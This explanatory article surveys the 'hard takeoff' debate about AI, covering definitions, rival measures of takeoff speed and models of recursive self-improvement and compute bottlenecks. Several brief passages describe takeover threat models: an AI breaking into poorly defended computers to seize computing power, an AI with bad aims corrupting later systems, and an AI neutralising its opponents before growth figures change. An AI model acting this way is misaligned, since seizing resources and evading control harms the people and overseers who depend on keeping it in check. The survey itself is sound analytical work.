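# The hard takeoff view of AI and who is said to hold it

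## What does the hard takeoff view claim?

A hard takeoff is a sudden, very fast rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any human's. People who discuss it usually picture it happening inside a single project over days or months, before anyone outside has time to respond. It is informally called "foom", after the sound of something expanding all at once. In a gradual takeoff, which many writers call soft or slow, AI makes the same advance over years or decades, and people outside can see the stages as they happen.

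People who hold the hard takeoff view think that AI, once it is about as able as people, will probably not develop the way technology did in the agricultural or industrial revolution. Someone can grant that a hard takeoff is possible without holding this view. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against foom in a long public debate in 2008, expected something like those revolutions. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling of his position, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each one gives the next inventors a starting point, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

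### From human level to superintelligence

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from one level of ability to a higher one, so its length depends on how the two levels are defined. The lower level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the policy research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

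The endpoint of takeoff is superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a system that thinks better than people do in almost every field they care about, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats this definition as the start of his argument. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has a sharp threshold. Current models already outdo people at many tasks and fall short at others, so the first AGI will be superhuman in many ways when it arrives, and two observers could disagree by years about when takeoff began.

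The classic argument that AI might cross this stretch quickly comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine would do it better than any person and could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step Good left implicit, that the process repeats. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

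Good did not say how long the explosion would take. His machine is also already far more capable than any human when the explosion starts, which on Bostrom's definition means that takeoff is over. To argue for a hard takeoff from Good's reasoning, one has to show that the loop of machines designing better machines could start earlier, with machines only about as good as human researchers, and still run fast. There are reasons to think it might. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, including that anyone with enough computing power can run them faster or copy them, memories included. But a fast loop that starts at human level is an addition to Good's argument and needs its own defence.

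Good also attached a condition. In the full sentence, quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he was not forecasting a disaster.

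Later writers call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves AI and each generation helps to build a better one. Ord uses the term very broadly. It covers a laboratory where people still do almost all the work and one where AI does everything, as well as systems that edit their own files and systems that build separate successors. It also includes loops that fizzle out or only multiply the speed of progress by some factor. An intelligence explosion is the case in which progress keeps accelerating. "Singularity" often appears in the same discussions but is a less useful term. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, people have used it inconsistently to mean very fast technological change, the feedback loop, or the idea that nobody can foresee what a much greater intelligence would do.

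### Four claims in one phrase

On the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, a hard takeoff is an expansion of AGI "in a matter of minutes, days, or months". The expansion is also abrupt and local, and the AI gains power without human control. A person can hold some of these four claims without the others.

Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. A three-month takeoff is moderate on his scale but hard on LessWrong's. His conclusion is therefore only partly a prediction of a hard takeoff, and whether he counts as a believer depends on which scale is used.

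Discontinuity means a jump far above what past progress would have led one to predict, which is different from speed. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Progress becomes extremely fast, but anyone who plotted the curve could have predicted it. AISafety.info attributes roughly this view to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a takeoff that is continuous throughout and eventually very fast. Progress can also be discontinuous without staying fast. For example, a laboratory might find a missing idea and build a model ten years ahead of the trend, after which progress returns to its old pace with superintelligence still a long way off.

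Locality is the claim that one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy advancing together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with foom and Hanson's opponent in 2008, treated locality as a separate question from whether the rise would be sharp. He argued for a sharp rise in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) and left locality for another post. The outline of his later report, in *New report* (2013), also has a separate heading for whether to expect a "local" foom in one project or a "global" one across the economy. According to AISafety.info, both men expect very fast change eventually, and much of their disagreement is about how widely it would spread. Locality does not require great speed. In the discussion under *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the same month as *Hard Takeoff*, a commenter replied to Hanson by supposing that a project might keep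 its work secret for two years, and still called the result "a local foom".

The remaining claim is that people outside the project lose the ability to steer or stop what happens. The AI may escape everyone's control, including its makers', or it may stay "docile", in Good's word, so that only its owners control it. People can also lose control without a fast takeoff. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses a 2025 proposal by Kulveit and colleagues, called "gradual disempowerment", in which human influence declines bit by bit. AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions, AI-made content floods the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy with no working channel for democratic participation.

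Speed is the only one of the four that every version of the view requires, though suddenness is nearly as essential. AISafety.info defines a hard takeoff as a transition that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually", and one reader of Yudkowsky's post took the term to mean "foom without warning". Suddenness in this sense does not require a strict discontinuity. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, with little warning, it would be natural to call the takeoff hard even if progress followed a smooth curve. Christiano's picture does not count as a hard takeoff because the steep part follows a long period in which weaker systems are already visibly changing the world. Strict discontinuity and locality are therefore very common features of the view but not essential ones. Loss of outside control is better understood as a predicted result of speed and locality.

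### Timelines are a separate matter

A timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach a given level. A timeline for AGI ends where takeoff begins. Someone who expects AGI next year, then ten years of slow, visible improvement, will sound far more alarmed today than someone who expects AGI no earlier than 2070 and superintelligence a week after that, but only the second person believes in a hard takeoff.

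Sarma and colleagues make the same point about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with a very short timeline. They think even this forecast may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path afterwards. They also cite a large poll of AI researchers in which the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the previous poll. That is a big shift in timelines, but it leaves open whether progress beyond that level would take a month or half a century.

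The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. But full automation also depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology. This is part of a third kind of timing, which they call diffusion, meaning how quickly AI's existing abilities spread through the economy. Takeoff and diffusion can happen at different speeds, so AI might improve enormously inside a laboratory while shops, hospitals and offices change little.

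Confusing timelines with takeoff is understandable, because the two are loosely connected. If AI begins to speed up AI research before it reaches human level, AGI will arrive sooner and progress after it will be faster. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has some reason to expect a fast takeoff, and vice versa. The connection doesn't hold for anyone who thinks progress gets much harder past human level.

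### Explosions without a hard takeoff, and the reverse

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense can be slow, at least for a long while, so it is not the same as a hard takeoff, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. Each cycle of improvement takes time because it requires running experiments, training the next model or manufacturing better chips, and Ord notes that for many such loops a single cycle may last months or years. If every generation takes a year to build, five generations take five years, however large the improvement at each step. Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" and also predicts a slow takeoff.

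A hard takeoff can also come from something other than self-improvement. In 2008, Yudkowsky called self-improvement the biggest contributor to the idea, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". In one of his examples, an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers all over the internet and soon has thousands of times its previous computing power. This jump comes from seized hardware rather than a better design, though faster self-improvement may follow. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky has since come to think that ordinary improvement of AI by human engineers may produce big enough leaps to cause a hard takeoff before self-improvement does.

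Genewein and colleagues describe recursive improvement as only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AIs that together achieve what no member could. The routes can run in parallel and compound. Only growth in computing power and data has a historical record to extrapolate from, which limits how confident forecasts about the other routes can be. They also doubt that the arrival of human-level AI would bring a single step change, and think a series of transformations is a better description. That would be uncomfortable for both camps, since there would be no single jump but some of the transformations may be very abrupt.

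### What hangs on the speed

If takeoff is gradual, each advance reaches the public and has visible effects before the next large one, so governments and rivals see what is coming, even if they respond badly. Sarma and colleagues describe a worrying alternative in which AI progress accelerates inside laboratories before much of it reaches the market, and outsiders learn about it from what the laboratories choose to release. Speed alone does not cause this secrecy, but it shortens the time a laboratory would need to keep its progress secret.

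Speed also determines whether people can correct their safety methods by trial and error. Engineers make most technologies safe by learning from failures while they are still small. With AI, people would need to notice when a control method failed on a moderately capable system and fix it before building a stronger one. Ord argues that larger jumps between successive models would remove this opportunity, and that a single AI with bad aims might deliberately corrupt every later system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the worry to institutions, which would have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error" over new laws and norms. Part of Ord's case depends on how much AI speeds up different kinds of work, because he expects self-improving AI to accelerate capabilities more than it accelerates safety research or society's understanding. That part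 would weaken if AI helped safety researchers just as much, though elections and courts would still run at their usual pace.

The hard takeoff view also claims that one actor could gain lasting dominance. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could obtain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that no power on Earth could stop it from getting its way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a sceptical review, identifies the fast takeoff as his major argument for this, since nothing that exists would have time to check the system's growth. Speed matters because a rival project six months behind the leader would never trail by more than a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff, but if takeoff lasted one month, the leader would finish five months before the rival began. This comparison covers only two projects, whereas Hanson's objection to Bostrom's book was about the leader and everyone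 else combined. He found it implausible that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, from which every project, including the leader, gets most of what it uses.

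## How is a hard takeoff told apart from a gradual one?

Writers on takeoff agree that speed matters but measure it differently. Some look at how long the AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. Others look at the world economy, at how progress compares with its past trend, or at how far the leading project has pulled ahead. The same events can therefore count as a fast takeoff by one measure and a slow one by another. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the main definitions. He compiled it because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed.

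### Clock time

Bostrom's scale measures the time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence, ranging from minutes for the fastest takeoffs to centuries for the slowest. *Superintelligence 6* describes his model, in which AI passes human level, then comes to drive most of its own improvement, then matches the whole of human civilisation, and only later reaches the endpoint, "strong superintelligence". Someone who measured only as far as the first system to outdo the best human scientists would get a shorter takeoff from the same events.

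The cut-offs also vary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow, with no category in between. They would therefore call a six-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. They also offer a second endpoint for a takeoff, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come long after superintelligence if businesses are slow to adopt the technology.

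Some recent work replaces "human level" with narrower milestones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, measures takeoff from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It uses an 18-month estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate assumes a laboratory working at full speed, with half its computing power used for capability research and 5% for safety.

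Tom Davidson, who built an influential economic model of takeoff, starts measuring much earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes his measure as the time between AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive labour, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that can automate nearly all of it. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. These three years can't be compared directly with the 18 months, because much of Davidson's period comes before AI can do everything a person can, when the 18-month period may not have started.

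Barnett also mentions a more basic objection to using clock time. Safety depends on how much work people can do on controlling AI before it becomes too powerful, and calendar time is only a rough guide to that. However, the amount of work is much harder to measure than time.

### World output

Christiano judges takeoff speed by economic growth instead of by the AI itself. In the definition that Barnett quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If no such four-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. The same ratio applies at other speeds, so in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

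Both outcomes require growth far above the world's recent rate of about 3% a year. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano's test is therefore whether the world will complete four years averaging at least 19% growth before it has a year of 100% growth.

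No recorded economic change has raised world growth to anywhere near 19% a year. Figures posted in the discussion under Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* put growth in 1700 at about 0.4% a year, which doubles output in roughly 170 years. Another comment there describes a 15-year doubling as "basically the fastest" the United States has ever managed. A "slow takeoff" in this literature would be almost four times as fast, across the whole world, and would then be followed by even faster growth. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano comparing it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

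A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total was barely above one unit and has almost doubled since. If human output stayed flat, annual growth would go from about 2% to 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100%. Even modest growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, making this a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition.

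The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If AI output quadrupled every year while human output grew at 3%, the world economy would grow by only about two thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. Year-by-year charts of the two cases would look similar to most people, but the test classifies one as gradual and the other as fast.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, checked whether the world economy had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Its report, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, lists two apparent cases, both around the time of early farming. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The period between 10,000 and 4000 BC probably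 also qualifies, but the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so even that was a slow takeoff by this measure.

Some people expect neither kind of takeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded from a set of economic indicators that growth of 20% a year is at least a century away. On that estimate, even Christiano's slow takeoff is at least that far off. The paper also finds that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute for labour. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth never becomes very high, with 30% in a year as a possible threshold. The label can mislead, since an economy growing at 25% a year would stay below that threshold but still double about every three years.

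### Where output misleads

World output is a convenient measure because statisticians already track it, but it may miss what people care about. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. An AI might win a political struggle or a war sooner than it could build enough factories and robots to change the growth figures. Output could then look normal until after the decisive events.

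Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which economic output doesn't track the speed of takeoff. In one, new technologies take years to spread, while a dangerous AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. The world has years of warning, because weaker AI is already very profitable and has caused alarming failures. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year once the delayed technologies and their much more advanced successors arrive. Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff despite the long warning. In the other, a government and a leading company requisition a country's major computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to get past its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The same test classes this as a slow takeoff, even though the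 loss of control is sudden.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it meets these five conditions: small failures give warning of large ones, the important AIs differ from one another, people are widely alarmed, many projects share the progress, and the world becomes strange before the critical moment. This measure is closer to what matters for safety, but it has no sharp threshold, and two people could easily score the same events differently.

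Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker than the scenarios. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual in the countries doing the conquering. Britain's population, for example, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world's grew by 0.09% and 0.18%. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the historical evidence. This suggests that output in the leading country is a better warning sign than world output, but an AI could still take control before either accelerates.

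Measured output also understates some kinds of progress. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it, by cost, ten times cheaper while the price of the other half stays the same. The basket now costs $55. If the first half had become ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over $50. Technology is far more advanced in the second case, but a given income buys only about a tenth more than in the first.

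### Continuity and locality

Testing for a discontinuity requires choosing something to measure and working out how fast it was improving before. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the choice with fishing hooks. If someone reports that hooks suddenly became much stronger, an investigator could measure their strength, their cost per year or the number of fish each one catches. A jump in strength might barely change the number of fish caught.

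One can express a jump in AI ability as the number of years it would have taken at the past rate of progress. If a measure of ability has been doubling annually and a new system scores a thousand times higher than the last, the system has arrived about ten years early. Barnett sees a difficulty in choosing which period of history to use as the trend, since that choice determines whether a change counts as a discontinuity. Economic growth was much faster in the 19th century than in the 18th, so someone who extrapolated from the 18th century would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

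A curve can also be continuous without being gradual. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it. For this reason, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues against using "slow" to mean "smooth" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon thinks a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time because AI starts contributing to AI research earlier, whereas a sharp one implies that AI contributes little until near the end. Policymakers who hear "slow" are likely to think they have many years. "Smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", would mislead them less.

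Part of the confusion comes from treating the periods before and during takeoff as one question. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed case in which AI improves gradually, visibly changing the world, until it is a little below human level, then crosses some threshold and improves very rapidly. The page quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world "already far up the slope" of a slow one. Predictions of years of visible change before takeoff and of a very fast final stretch may therefore both be right.

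Locality has to be measured separately, and the natural way is to compare the gap between the leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the 20th century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by between one month and five years. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff on his scale and shorter than a slow one. The shape of the curve also matters, because a modest lead can be decisive if most of the rise comes late. In one of Bostrom's examples, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead, so the two projects' takeoffs overlap. But most of the rise comes in the last three months, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the steep part.

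A takeoff can be very fast without being local. Barnett points out that although Hanson opposed foom, he thought AI might make the economy double in a matter of months.

### Years of technology per year

Ajeya Cotra, who has written several widely used forecasts of AI progress, proposed another yardstick in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (February 2026). She starts with the average pace of progress over roughly the past 20 years in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. Her yardstick is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

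Cotra describes three camps:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI that fully automates AI research becomes unimaginably superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little in that time. Afterwards it takes only months, weeks or days to create inventions that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include the physical work of making chips, power and machines. Progress is more gradual and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all of science. The world is still unrecognisable within years.
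- **No takeoff.** Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down.

This measure avoids arguments about when AI becomes "superintelligent" because it is based on what the AI enables people or machines to build. It can also be used to explain why a lead might matter. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader can probably impose its will on everyone else, but not if it becomes a lead of only seven months. There is no agreed way to count a year of progress across batteries, materials and spacecraft, so for now the measure works better for comparing opinions than for scoring events.

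Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it belong to the third camp. She also warns that people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI". Because a milder definition is met sooner, they measure takeoff from an earlier point, which makes their expected takeoff look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

### One invented case

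Suppose a laboratory automates its AI research in January, using systems about as capable as its staff, and has superintelligence by August. Its internal measures of ability rise steeply but smoothly, so anyone with the data could have projected the August result. No rival has automated its research by August. World output grows by 3% that year, as it did in the years before. The next year, factories built to the superintelligence's designs double world output, and physical technology advances as far as it previously would have in two centuries.

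| Yardstick | What happens in this case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Seven months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's clock time | The same seven months | Fast |
| Christiano's output test | Output doubles in a year after growing about 13% in the previous four | Fast |
| Continuity with past trends | Ability follows a curve that insiders could project | Gradual |
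| Locality | One laboratory finishes before any rival starts | Hard |
| Cotra's technology measure | Two centuries of progress in one calendar year | Fast |

These verdicts can all be correct because they answer different questions, and a small change to the story would alter only some of them. If regulation and a shortage of factories held the economy back, output might grow at 20% or 30% a year for several years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff would then be slow by Christiano's definition, even though nothing inside the laboratory had changed. Sarma and colleagues note that his definition and Bostrom's can diverge in this way whenever rapid gains happen in laboratories before anyone deploys them.

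Whether the takeoff counts as continuous also depends on the observer. Outsiders who saw only the laboratory's public releases would have no steep curve to extrapolate, so a superintelligence announced in August would be an enormous jump for them. Most people would reasonably call the whole episode a hard takeoff. The definition in LessWrong's wiki entry *AI takeoff* includes abruptness, so it fits the outsiders' experience better than the insiders'.

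Some tests also produce results too late to be useful. Nobody could apply Christiano's test in August, because the one-year doubling would not be complete until the end of the following year.

### Four questions to ask of any statement

Public remarks about takeoff rarely come with a definition. Four questions usually bring out what the speaker has committed to.

1. How fast? A duration means little without a start and a finish. "A few years" from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work is a very different prediction from "a few years" after AI matches people at everything.
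2. How sudden? Words like "gradual", "smooth" and "continuous" may describe only the shape of the curve. A person can use all three and still expect superintelligence within a year of AGI.
3. How local? Someone who expects the whole economy to accelerate together, as Hanson does, shares the hard takeoff view's belief in great speed but not its belief in a single winner.
4. Is it a forecast or a conditional? Cotra's three camps all start from the supposition that AI can do the intellectual work of science in 2028, and describing them does not commit her to that date. Likewise, someone who says that self-improving AI would leave people behind within weeks has not said how likely anyone is to build it.

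## What mechanism would make a takeoff hard, and what could prevent it?

The usual argument for a hard takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Bostrom described the speed of this process with a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter, so a highly recalcitrant system gains little from a lot of work.

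While people supply the effort, it grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once the AI supplies most of it, every improvement in the AI also increases the effort. Suppose an AI that is twice as intelligent does twice as much research. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. The intervals shrink only if recalcitrance falls, and they lengthen if it rises. A hard takeoff therefore requires high enough returns to research as well as a feedback loop.

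The ratio is hard to apply because intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Most formal models avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with the amount of research AI can do on a given stock of computer chips, which is easier to measure.

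### The returns parameter

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in these terms. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

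Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models.

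To see whether such a workforce would accelerate progress, let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research done so far. The simplest model is

A = R^r

where r is the returns parameter. It gives the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

Each doubling of A requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates, but if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

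The table follows ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, starting with a doubling that takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 7 years | About 27 years |

At r = 2, the first five doublings take almost 17 months and the next five take three. This is the pattern people imagine when they think of a hard takeoff. At r = 0.7, AI is still doing all the research and still improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The cases would be hard to tell apart at first, because the first doubling takes six months in all of them and the second takes about four months at r = 2, six at r = 1 and eight at r = 0.7.

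The model also doesn't establish that AI would become superintelligent, because a thousandfold rise in A could mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it gives something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### How well does anyone know r?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the model predicts acceleration in all three. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take a little over three years at r = 1.2 and about 21 months at r = 1.9. But the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

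Other estimates are similarly uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates of 1.2 for computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6) and 0.83 for computer chess (range about 0.5 to 1.1).

Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate a possible pace. They write r as λ/β, where λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which matches the formula above when λ is 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

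A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Other models usually cap λ at 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but it shows that the pace depends on λ as well as r.

There are more serious problems with the data, most of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge:

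- The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Some of what looks like a return to research may really have come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. On fixed hardware, r would then be lower.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. Including them would raise r.
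- The model needs the efficiency of running AI, since this determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have. The available estimates measure the efficiency of training instead.
- Ho and Whitfill count researchers by counting the authors of papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed.
- Economists have tested these equations on industries where growth was a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

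Some of these errors bias the estimate of r upward and others downward, so correcting them could move it in either direction. The evidence makes r > 1 plausible but doesn't establish it. r can't stay above 1 forever, because software eventually reaches physical and computational limits.

### The compute bottleneck

The calculation above assumes that researchers are the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A more efficient AI can do far more thinking on the same chips, but the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. This compute bottleneck is probably the most important objection to a software-only explosion.

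How much limited computing power matters depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. They are complements if ideas are of little use until someone tests them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

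Suppose thinking and computing power start out equal and have equal weight in the standard formula. At σ = 2, increasing thinking alone by a factor of 100 produces about 30 times as much research. At σ = 0.5, it produces slightly less than twice as much, and no amount of additional thinking can more than double research output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as returns to research are high enough, which is the same condition as r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits a ceiling. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

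They then estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so the two inputs looked like strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

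The answers differ because, relative to wages, computing power became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as its price fell, which suggests they were using it in place of labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

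Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, many of the wages are guesses based on job postings and similar sources, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they used a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used one third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may define research differently.

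A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because if research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs being compared. Whitfill and Wu accept that this estimate "could be badly wrong". But if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

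One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use scaling laws to predict how a large model will perform from the results of much smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu point out that this is a one-time gain, so removing the bottleneck would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

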